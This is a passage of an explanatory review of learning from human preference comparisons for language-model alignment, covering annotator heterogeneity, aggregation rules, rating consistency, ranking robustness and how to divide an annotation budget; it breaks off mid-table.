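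*Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (2020) introduced a method for estimating one person's ideal point together with the metric. Canal and colleagues extended it to many people in 2022, but their method requires each person to make a number of comparisons proportional to D, the number of features.

Wang and colleagues prove that if each person makes D or fewer comparisons, the answers are generally compatible with every possible metric. This remains true with infinitely many people, even if each of them reports exactly how much they prefer one response. A single feature is enough to see why. Let m be the weight of this feature in the squared distance. A person with ideal point u compares responses at 1 and 0 and reports the difference between their squared distances:

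m(1 − u)² − m(0 − u)² = m − 2mu

If the report is −1, the metric m could be 1 with an ideal point u of 1, or 2 with an ideal point of 0.75. A second person's answer would not help, because it would add another unknown ideal point. But if the same person also compares responses at 2 and 0, the report is 4m − 4mu. Subtracting twice the first report leaves 2m, which gives m. With 4,096 features, each person would have to make more than 4,096 comparisons.

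The proof allows ideal points to take any values, even ones that depend on which questions each person received. Assigning questions at random would rule out that dependence. In the example, the average reports on the two pairs would then depend only on m and the average ideal point, so a developer could work out m even if different people judged each pair. The impossibility therefore applies to methods that treat each person's ideal point as a separate unknown and ignore how the questions were assigned. If people only say which response they prefer, random assignment helps less directly, because the averages are then win rates rather than average differences.

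Wang and colleagues propose having each person compare responses within a large set that varies along only a few dimensions. The developer can then combine the partial metrics from different sets. If a set varies along a single line, such as one answer written at several lengths, two comparisons per person can be enough, even if people's ideal points lie off the line.

With D features, the method needs at least D(D + 1)/2 lines, which is 55 for ten features but 8.4 million for 4,096. In simulations with ten features and 80 lines, Wang and colleagues recovered the metric well from two noisy comparisons per person. The method also worked when responses lay slightly off the lines, but it became less reliable as the distance grew.

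### People with unusual tastes

Borrowing from other annotators works best for people who resemble them. The estimate for someone with few answers is close to the common pattern, so it is wrong if their tastes are rare. Suppose that 95% of people choose secular responses over religious ones 80% of the time, and the other 5% do so 20% of the time. Even if the developer knows both types exactly, a person who chooses one religious response is still more likely to belong to the larger group. The table shows how often the developer identifies people correctly by picking the more probable type.

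| Answers from each person | Small group identified correctly | Large group identified correctly | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 99% | 97% |
| 5 | 74% | 99% | 98% |
| 9 | 91% | 99.7% | 99% |

With three answers from each person, the method is right about 97% of people overall but wrong about half of the minority. Measures of average accuracy, such as those in the LoRe tests, can therefore hide this failure.

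Statisticians call this pull towards the common pattern shrinkage, and it minimises the total number of mistakes. If the developer ignored the sizes of the groups, three answers would identify 90% of each group correctly. But the majority is 19 times the size of the minority, so most of the people assigned to the minority would belong to the majority.

More answers from the same person reduce this error, but they don't help if training never found a pattern that fits that person's taste. A model with few types or components lowers its average loss most by fitting common tastes, so it may have no component for a rare one. A new person with that rare taste then gets the closest available mixture, however many questions they answer. LoRe also doesn't allow negative personal weights, so it can represent someone who dislikes exactly what one component rewards only if another component rewards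 the opposite.

A developer can identify people with rare tastes only if there are enough of them among the annotators and the model can represent another pattern of preferences. Recruiting more annotators helps if the recruits include such people.

In the test with four countries, EM-DPO was least accurate at predicting the choices of British users, the smallest group. Shrinkage doesn't seem to be the reason, because models trained with users' countries known did no better for Britain.

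### Turning individual estimates into one policy

A service that knows who is asking can use that person's estimated preferences. But often it doesn't know, or it wants to give everyone the same answer, for example about safety. The developer then has to combine the estimates. In the earlier example, 60 people value a secular, a balanced and a faith-based response at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and 40 people value them at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Choosing a single response by three different rules gives:

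| Rule | Response | Utility for the 60 | Utility for the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | Faith-based | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Balanced | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Smallest largest regret | Faith-based | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) follows the second rule. It sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each group and trains the language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' rewards. Park and colleagues call this the egalitarian principle from social choice theory.

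A group's regret is the utility it loses by not getting its own best policy. The balanced response gives the 60 people a regret of 0.1 and the 40 people a regret of 0.5, whereas the faith-based one gives them 0.3 and 0. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours the faith-based response. A group that would be dissatisfied with any policy can determine the outcome of the max-min rule, but it has little effect on this rule because its regret is small under every policy.

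To minimise the largest regret, Chidambaram and colleagues start from the types EM-DPO inferred. They train one policy on everyone's comparisons, measure each type's regret, give more weight to annotators who probably belong to high-regret types, and repeat. In the simulation with four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. In the simulation with personality types, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14. They measured regret against the models trained for the inferred types, so if EM-DPO misses a minority, that minority's losses aren't counted.

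*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that the target should be average utility. Comparisons determine a group's utilities only up to an added constant, so adding a constant should not change which response a rule selects. If we add 0.5 to all the utilities of the 60 people in the example, none of their choices change, but the max-min rule now selects the faith-based response, which gives the groups utilities of 0.9 and 1.0.

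Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' utilities avoid this problem, which rules out max-min and Nash welfare. If everyone gets equal weight, the weighted sum reduces to the average utility.

The theorem applies only to rules that score a response by combining the groups' utilities for that response. It doesn't cover regret, because regret also depends on each group's favourite response. Adding a constant to a group's utilities doesn't change its regret. A developer who has put everyone's utilities on a common scale could still defend max-min. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

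Shirali and colleagues also used survey data to check how far pooled training could depart from average utility. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated utilities for each political group and found that the Borda count, which pooled training follows, ranked first an answer that every group ranked only second or third, whereas average utility favoured "not at all likely". The Borda winner changed for 136 of 1,519 survey questions when they varied how often each answer was compared with the others.

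### What it takes to learn the average

Average utility can't be learned from anonymous comparisons, so Shirali and colleagues ask how much annotator information a developer needs to train a policy directly, as DPO does. Knowing which comparisons came from the same annotator is enough for an approximate correction.

Suppose that half of the people prefer A by 0.4 and the other half prefer B by 0.2, with β = 5. A is better on average by 0.1, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that A would win 62% of comparisons if everyone had this average preference. In fact A wins 57%, because disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50%. DPO ignores this effect. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of a Taylor expansion:

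win rate ≈ σ(g) + ½ × σ″(g) × V

Here g is β times the average utility gap, V is the variance of people's gaps on the same scale, and σ″ is the second derivative of the Bradley–Terry curve. To estimate V, the developer trains a model to predict both of a person's answers to any two comparisons, then evaluates the model on two identical comparisons, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. In the example, the corrected formula correctly predicts 57%.

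The correction works less well when preferences are very unequal. In the 75/25 population, B is better on average, but A wins 55% of comparisons. From the true average, the uncorrected formula predicts that A wins 38%, and the corrected one predicts 43%, so a policy trained to match the actual 55% would still favour A. In a small simulation, Shirali and colleagues found that a stronger correction than the theory suggests brought the policy closer to the right one.

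With more information, the developer can learn the average exactly. Suppose that one person of every type judges each pair, and that the types are equally common. The developer keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. If the errors are independent, the odds that a unanimous choice favours A are

exp(β × (sum of the types' utility gaps))

because multiplying the types' individual odds adds up the exponents. Dividing the logarithm of these odds by β and by the number of types gives the average gap. Shirali and colleagues turn this into a modified DPO loss that finds the best policy when data are unlimited, a property called consistency.

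The method wastes a lot of data. The 75/25 population corresponds to four types: three that prefer A by 0.2 and one that prefers B by 1.0. Their choices are unanimous for only 2.2% of pairs. Of these, 88% favour B, which gives the correct average gap of 0.10. The developer would pay for four labels on each of the other 97.8% of pairs and learn nothing from them.

Shirali and colleagues consider the case where there are more than three types of people and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference model must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer who trains the policy directly must therefore give up either consistency or efficient use of the data.

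In an experiment with Llama-3-8B, three simulated annotator types preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For policies, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. The researchers drew new answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so they never discarded a pair. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of training on unanimous labels, but not how many pairs would have to be discarded with real annotators.

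They suggest giving up direct training instead. A developer can fit a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, use the averages to relabel the comparisons and then run DPO on the new labels. This uses all the data and is consistent if the individual reward models are accurate. However, the developer has to train and store more models, and any errors in the estimates for small groups carry over into the average.

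### An ensemble that matches the population

A developer can also keep several reward models instead of combining them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward model in an ensemble a weight and requires the weights to match the population on every pair, a property called pairwise calibration. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the reward models that score A higher should have 60% of the total weight. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares. Pairwise calibration depends only on win rates, so the method doesn't need annotator identifiers.

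The reward models therefore may not correspond to real people. An ensemble with one reward model for ABC and one for CBA would be perfectly calibrated to the earlier BAC/CAB electorate, although nobody in that electorate holds either ranking.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for one prompt with exact win rates, but small ensembles can come close. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 people chosen at random, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that the number of reward models needed is at most proportional to one over the allowed error.

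In practice, they add reward models one at a time and train each to reduce the remaining error. They report that the resulting ensembles are better calibrated than the best possible single reward function. That baseline is easy to beat because, under their definition, a single function always predicts that 0% or 100% of people prefer a response, so its squared error on a 60–40 split is at least 0.16.

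A developer who trains a separate policy for each reward model can show users several answers, merge the answers into one, choose the policy that fits a user's stated preferences, or draw a policy at random according to the ensemble's weights. In the example of 100 people, the two groups' own reward models form a calibrated ensemble with weights of 60% and 40%. Drawing one of the two resulting policies at random gives an average utility of 0.53, compared with 0.56 if everyone gets the balanced response and 0.82 if people can choose between both groups' favourites.

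Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove outliers from an ensemble without making calibration much worse. They define an outlier as a reward model that disagrees with the population much more often than the best possible one does. Suppose 97% of people share one ranking and 3% have the reverse. Removing the reward model for the 3% raises the squared error from 0 to 0.0009. The aim is to exclude extreme or undesirable views, but the measure depends only on how often a reward model disagrees with other people, so the 3% would lose their reward model whether they wanted dangerous advice or just shorter answers.

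## What preference datasets show about disagreement and stability

A developer needs to know whether dissenting annotators would give the same answer again before treating them as a minority with its own preferences. One answer from each annotator can't show this. A 70% win rate for A could mean that everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 30% of the time, or that 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B. In both cases, two people chosen at random give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

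Asking the same people again would settle it. If the 30% are errors, people repeat their own answer 58% of the time, no more often than they agree with a stranger. If the 30% are a minority, everyone repeats their answer. Provided that a person's errors are independent, the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between people is

(agreement with oneself − agreement with others) / (1 − agreement with others)

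If people repeated their own answers 79% of the time in this example, the stable share would be one half.

The calculation needs both the rate at which annotators disagree with each other and the rate at which they change their own answers, measured on the same questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice, so most of them supply only the first rate.

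### Measured agreement

| Data | Agreement between people | Consistency of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 72% | – |
| MultiPref (four people per pair) | 61% of pairs without a clear division | – |
| HelpSteer2 (three to five people per pair) | 76% of pairs without a clear division | – |
| Chatbot answers that use personal information | – | 68% same choice after three days |
| PRISM, near-identical exchanges | – | 80% of ratings less than 15 points apart |
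| PluriHarms, reworded prompts | – | 71% of ratings within 15 points |
| Ratings of how similar two responses are | 78% within one point of five | 100% within one point of five |

The summaries come from a set of 64,832 judgments that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that annotators agreed 72% of the time, and that using the majority answer of three annotators can raise this to 77%. Either errors or a real minority preference could produce a rise of this size. If every pair had an 83/17 split for either reason, two people would agree 72% of the time, and one person would agree with the majority of three others 78% of the time.

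For that dataset, the researchers also judged some pairs themselves. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and agreement rose to about 95% after discussion. Talking resolved most of their disagreements, perhaps because they pointed out details that others had missed or simply persuaded one another.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed individual annotators' answers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counted a pair as divided if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of 10,000 pairs were divided, as were 24% of 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

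These shares depend on how many people judge each pair. If four annotators had the same preferences but each erred 12% of the time, at least one would dissent on about 40% of pairs. Errors are a less convincing explanation for the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which some annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

The researchers read a sample of divided pairs and noted how the responses differed. Length was a likely cause of disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while mistakes in the responses contributed in 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste rather than annotator error. But a difference in length only shows what people may have disagreed about. To show that their tastes are stable, one would have to check that people who chose the shorter response in one pair also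 do so in others.

Many answers from the same person can show whether their preferences are stable. For the Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who each saw 20 prompts and picked one of four responses to each. They scored the choices from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular) and averaged each person's scores. The averages varied widely within every country, but some of that spread would occur by chance. Because the survey also covered other values, perhaps only seven of each person's prompts measured this one. If everyone chose traditional, balanced and secular responses with equal probability, averages over seven prompts would have a standard deviation of 0.15, and about 95% of people would score between 0.2 and 0.8. Comparing people's averages on two halves of their prompts would show how much of the spread is stable.

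People can be quite inconsistent in their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The 20% figure for inconsistent ratings may be too low. To produce the paper's average difference of 23.7 points over all 683 pairs, the inconsistent ratings would have to differ by about 60 points on average, but the 44 cases that the researchers examined closely differed by 35. On the other hand, PRISM's participants rated several responses side by side, so a rating could change because the alternatives did, even if the person's preferences stayed the same.

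In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, similarity ratings from different annotators differed by more than one point in 22% of cases, but repeat ratings from the same annotator never did. The larger disagreements therefore seem to come almost entirely from stable differences in how people judge similarity, though this may not be true of preferences.

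For preferences, the closest evidence is the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Its participants judged answers to their own questions, so the test doesn't show how often other people would have agreed with them. The stable share would be 20% if others would have agreed 60% of the time, and 36% if they would have agreed half the time. These figures are rough illustrations rather than estimates, because the test had only ten people and 75 repeated judgments.

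### Differences that annotators overlook

Votes can also split because annotators miss a difference they would care about. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by letting β vary from one comparison to another. One response may be far worse than the other because of a subtle error, but if few annotators notice the error, β is close to zero and the win rate stays near 50%. As with careless annotators, a large gap that people overlook can produce the same win rate as a small gap they notice.

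Collecting more answers of the same kind does not separate the two. Even if the developer knows β, the number of answers needed to tell which response is better grows roughly in proportion to 1/β² when β is small, so halving the attention given to a comparison means collecting about four times as many answers.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier 60/55/90 example, the reward model ranks B first although A wins most of its comparisons with both B and C. These win rates could arise even if everyone prefers A. This would happen if everyone valued A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0, and β were 0.8 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 4.4 for B against C. β might vary like this if, for instance, C contained an error that is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A.

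If β were the same everywhere and everyone had the same utilities, the odds would multiply along any chain of responses. Xing tested this on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes covering 74 pairs of models, after removing ties and rarely compared pairs. The method splits the log odds into a part that one score per model can explain and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes with no real cyclic pattern. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

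The departure from a single score is small. After a rough allowance for noise, describing each model by one number loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, and a vote contains at most one bit. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, 6% of simulations showed a pattern at least as strong. The simulations also treat all votes as independent, so they may understate the role of chance if some visitors voted many times. As Xing acknowledges, cyclic patterns can also result from pooling votes across people with different preferences, or across prompts on which preferences differ. The votes are evidence against a single score per model, but they don't show that limited attention is the reason.

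Telling whether two options were close or the annotator overlooked a difference between them requires more information than the choice, such as how long it took. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters chose the angles, so they knew how large each difference was. Reliability varied sixfold between people. According to the fitted curves, the least reliable person would judge the smallest difference correctly 61% of the time and the most reliable person 94%.

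People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits). A single response time contained much more (0.035 bits), but still so little that a developer would have to average many of them. It is also unclear how well this would work for chatbot responses, where a slow choice may only mean that the text was long.

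### When both responses are acceptable

Sometimes neither of two responses is better. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to mark each response as acceptable or not, instead of choosing between responses. For each of 107 prompts, which often concerned religion, language or politics, three people judged three responses.

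For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the three responses. The paper treats this as consensus that picking a single winner would hide. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, a majority would still have accepted at least two responses for 80% of the prompts. The 79% therefore shows that people accepted most of what they saw, but not that they agreed on which responses were acceptable.

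The individual answers imply that if the researchers had shown each person a random two of the three responses, both would have been acceptable 41% of the time, neither 11% of the time, and exactly one 48% of the time. When both or neither were acceptable, a forced choice might reflect a slight preference or none at all.

People often declare a tie when they can. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* rated the two answers about the same in 18% of usable judgments, and 31% of the Arena votes in Xing's data were ties. Dropping ties from a dataset, as InstructGPT's developers did, makes people look more decided than they are.

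### How far rankings move when the data change

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to confirm the change.

| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
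|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both of the Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model; the two weaker models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these move a Bradley–Terry score the most. Removing the two votes put that version ahead of another version of GPT-4.

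This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the two versions were practically tied. If a model has taken part in 5,000 votes, removing two surprising losses would raise its score by about 0.002, while the ordinary standard error of the score would be about 0.03. Confidence intervals would therefore already show that two models this close can't be reliably separated. But Huang and colleagues also found arenas in which one model ranked first even after allowing for confidence intervals, yet lost its sole lead when a small share of votes was removed.

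MT-bench, which has expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues think the experts and questions are the likely reason. They also find that robustness depends on the gap between scores, so a clearer leader among MT-bench's six models could be part of the explanation.

Removing annotators can change the results more than removing a few votes. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of annotators had rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the verdicts towards leniency. But someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of this pattern may come from how people use the scale. If so, filtering for consistency could remove lenient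 annotators whose opinions are genuine.

The choice of pairs also affects what a reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each. One was trained on pairs with high agreement, one on pairs with low agreement, one on pairs with a range of agreement, and one on pairs chosen at random. The model trained on a range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on low agreement was the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical.

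| Training pairs | Correlation with factual consistency | Correlation with coherence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Range of agreement | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Low agreement | 0.41 | −0.04 |

A developer who keeps only the pairs that annotators agree on may therefore end up with a different standard of quality as well as a cleaner dataset. This experiment changed the pairs rather than the annotators, but Chua and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues, which found that the annotators' demographic make-up can change how the trained model behaves.

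### Testing whether an aggregate is stable

A dataset with annotator identifiers lets researchers check how much its results depend on who took part. One way is to draw n annotators at random with replacement, keep all the answers from each one drawn, and refit the scores. The spread of the results over perhaps 1,000 repetitions shows how much they would vary with a different sample of similar people.

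Resampling individual comparisons rather than annotators treats every answer as if it came from a new person. This makes little difference if most people answer once, but it can badly understate the standard error if a few people answer thousands of times. Suppose that stable differences between people account for 5% of the variation in whether they choose the longer of two responses. If 240,000 people each make one comparison, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.1 percentage points. If 40 people each make 6,000 comparisons, it is 1.8 points, about the same as for 800 independent answers. Resampling comparisons would give 0.1 points in both cases.

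Another test is to divide the annotators into two random halves, fit the scores on each half and compare the rankings. If the rankings differ, the dataset has too few people to support the ranking. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset on advertising in chatbot answers, reports split-half reliabilities of 0.975 for labelled adverts and 0.966 for unlabelled ones, from splitting the annotated data at random. If a split leaves some of a person's answers in each half, that person's habits make the halves more alike, so splitting by annotator is safer.

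The correlation between halves can be high even when people disagree. If a population consists of two equal camps with opposite preferences, two large random halves will both have win rates near 50%. The correlation can also be close to 1 when the top of the ranking is uncertain. With ten models whose scores are mostly far apart, the halves may produce the same ranking except for the order of the top two.

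A third check is to predict the choices of people who were not in the training data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* divided participants into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Its model predicted 72.8% of choices correctly, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly. The repeat test suggested that people pick their preferred answer about 85% of the time even when they call it much better, so perfect knowledge of each person's preferences would give only about 85% accuracy. A single ranking for everyone can be right at most 70% of the time on a pair that splits people 70/30, whatever the reason for the split.

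Testing on annotators who weren't in the training data shows whether a model has learned the habits of particular annotators. But if the new annotators come from the same source as the training annotators, the test doesn't show how the model would do with other groups. A developer can check that by leaving a whole country, language or age group out of the training data and testing on it.

These tests compare annotators with other annotators, so none of them can detect an error that all annotators share. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a formula for the average squared error when r annotators estimate what a group thinks and a developer averages their estimates:

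b² + γV + (1 − γ)V / r

Here b is the annotators' common bias, V is the variance of individual errors around it, and γ is the correlation between two annotators' errors. Only the last term shrinks as r grows. If b is 0, individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and γ is 0.1, the typical error is 12.6 points with three annotators and 8.7 with ten, but it never falls below 6.3. Measuring b would require knowing the right answer. Shared errors improve the results of the tests because they make annotators agree more.

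The tests also can't detect preferences for responses that nobody saw. In the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the values that 21 language models expressed in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. A dataset built from such responses could give the same ranking in every random half of the annotators and still leave out what many of them wanted. The tests can't detect whether annotators understood the question differently from the developer, either. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently. If the developer wanted to know which response was more comforting, even a perfectly stable ranking based on such answers would not show that.

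## Dividing a fixed annotation budget

A developer who can afford 10,000 comparisons has to decide how many people to ask, how many comparisons each person makes, how many people judge each pair, and which pairs to show. If five people judge each pair, the budget covers only 2,000 different pairs.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on collecting data for reward models, reports that each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators together made 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is an average of at least 4,000 per person.

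### How many comparisons to ask of each person

Suppose the developer wants to estimate an average, such as how often people choose the more secular of two responses. Each person has their own tendency to do so. Let B be the variance of this tendency between people, and W the average variance of one person's answers around their own tendency. The mean of k answers from one person has variance B + W/k, because further answers average out W but not B. Averaging over n people divides this by n:

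variance = B/n + W/(nk)

The first term depends only on the number of people, and the second depends only on the total number of comparisons. If every comparison costs the same, asking more people for fewer comparisons each therefore always gives a better estimate of the average.

The correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ = B/(B + W). The effective sample size is the number of answers from entirely different people that would give the same precision. Dividing the variance of a single answer, B + W, by the variance above gives

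effective sample size = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For 10,000 comparisons and a correlation of 0.1, the results are:

| Comparisons per person | People | Effective sample size | Standard error of a 50% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 5,000 | 9,091 | 0.5 points |
| 6 | 1,667 | 6,667 | 0.6 points |
| 50 | 200 | 1,695 | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99 | 5.0 points |

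One person's comparisons are worth at most 1/ρ independent answers, which is ten in this example. At the same correlation, 20 annotators' comparisons are worth at most 200, even if they make 100,000 in total. The correlation depends on the question. It may be high for a matter of taste, such as length, and close to zero when trained annotators all check the same facts.

In practice, a new person usually costs more than another comparison from someone who is already there. If recruiting someone costs as much as c comparisons, a budget worth C comparisons pays for C/(c + k) people. Multiplying the variance by C then gives

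(B + W/k) × (c + k) = Bc + W + Bk + Wc/k

Only the last two terms depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of comparisons per person is

k = √(c × W/B) = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If recruiting a person costs four times as much as a comparison and ρ is 0.1, the optimal number of comparisons per person is √(4 × 9) = 6. A budget equal to the cost of 10,000 comparisons then covers 1,000 people who make six comparisons each, for an effective sample size of 4,000. The same budget would cover 2,000 people making one comparison each, for an effective sample size of only 2,000.

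The developer doesn't need to know ρ exactly, because three or twelve comparisons per person would still give an effective sample size of about 3,570. But a very different ρ would change the best k, which at the same prices is 14 if ρ is 0.02 and 2 if ρ is 0.5.

With a correlation of 0.1, one comparison per person is best only if recruiting someone costs less than about a fifth as much as a comparison. This may be true of an arena whose visitors come without being recruited. At the other extreme, InstructGPT's contractors each ranked the responses to about 830 prompts. If each ranking counts as one answer, 830 per contractor would be best only if recruiting a contractor cost as much as 76,000 rankings. Screening and instruction are expensive, but they are unlikely to cost that much. A better argument for a small team is that its members learn to apply the same guidelines, which reduces both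 their errors and the differences between them.

### A mixed design

The calculation applies only to averages. To estimate the spread of preferences, a developer has to separate B from W, which requires at least two linked answers from some people, but not from everyone.

When the win rate is 50%, two answers from the same person agree with probability (1 + ρ)/2, or 55% if ρ is 0.1. The rate of agreement therefore gives an estimate of ρ. Here are five ways to spend 10,000 comparisons, ignoring recruitment costs:

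| Design | People | Effective sample size for the average | Standard error of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers once | 10,000 | 10,000 | no estimate possible |
| 8,000 answer once, 1,000 answer twice | 9,000 | 9,818 | 0.03 |
| 8,000 answer once, 400 answer five times | 8,400 | 9,429 | 0.02 |
| Everyone answers twice | 5,000 | 9,091 | 0.014 |
| Everyone answers five times | 2,000 | 7,143 | 0.009 |

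The third design loses less than 6% of the effective sample size and still estimates ρ well enough to show that it is not zero. Five answers from one person form ten pairs, so 400 people supply 4,000 pairs. In the second design, the same 2,000 comparisons supply only 1,000 pairs. To reach the effective sample size in the table, the developer has to weight each answer from the five-answer group about 0.7 times as much as an answer from someone who gave only one.

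The developer should choose people for the longer session at random, before anyone has answered, instead of relying on those who happen to come back. The questions to ask them depend on what the developer wants to know. Asking each person several different questions shows which preferences go together, and repeating a question after a few days helps separate error from stable disagreement. Estimating higher moments, or exactly how strongly people feel, would take far more than 400 people or five answers each.

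If recruiting an annotator costs four times as much as a comparison, the mixed design is unnecessary, because everyone should answer about six questions anyway and this gives the developer linked answers at no extra cost.

### One label per pair or five

Suppose that annotators identify the better response 70% of the time. If five people judge each pair, the probability that at least three of them are right, and so the majority is right, is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84. With 10,000 answers, the developer can get one answer on each of 10,000 pairs and have about 7,000 correct labels, or get five answers on each of 2,000 pairs and have about 1,670.

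A budget of 10,000 annotations can label 10,000 pairs once or 2,000 pairs five times each. Taking the majority of five answers reduces random errors but discards the margin of the vote. At a win rate of 70%, the majority label retains about 54% of the information that the five answers contain about the win rate, so 2,000 majority labels contain about as much of this information as 5,400 single labels. A reward model also averages over similar pairs, so it can cancel out many random errors without repeated labels, and 10,000 pairs cover more of the ways in which responses differ.

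Keeping all five answers preserves the margin, but answers about the same pair are still correlated. The formula for effective sample size applies to pairs as it does to people, with r in place of k. If annotators prefer the more secular response by 70 to 30 on half of the pairs and the less secular one by 70 to 30 on the other half, two answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.16. An average over all pairs is then about as precise with 2,000 pairs judged five times as with 6,100 pairs judged once.

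If the 30% are people who prefer the other response, the majority label removes opinions instead of errors. The minority's preference appears in 30% of single labels but in only 16% of majority labels from five people, because at least three of the five must belong to the minority. With 25 people per pair, it appears in less than 2%. A developer who has already paid for five answers can avoid this by training the model to predict the share of people who chose each response.

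A developer who wants to know the win rate of a particular pair, for example to find the pairs that divide people, needs more than five labels for that pair. At a win rate of 70%, five labels leave a standard error of 20 percentage points, and reducing it to five points takes labels from 84 people.

#### Studies of items and raters

Most research on this trade-off concerns test data, which developers use to find out which of two models better matches human judgment. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated people sorting items such as social media comments into categories, and fitted the simulation to real datasets. One model drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, and the other from that distribution with 30% noise mixed in. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that reliably showed the first model to be better.

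They measured the models in several ways. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer for each item with the majority's. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers, so it can distinguish a 51% majority from a 99% one. In the table, brackets show the number of raters per item that worked best at the smallest sufficient budget.

| Data | Ratings needed for accuracy | Ratings needed for total variation |
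|---|---|---|
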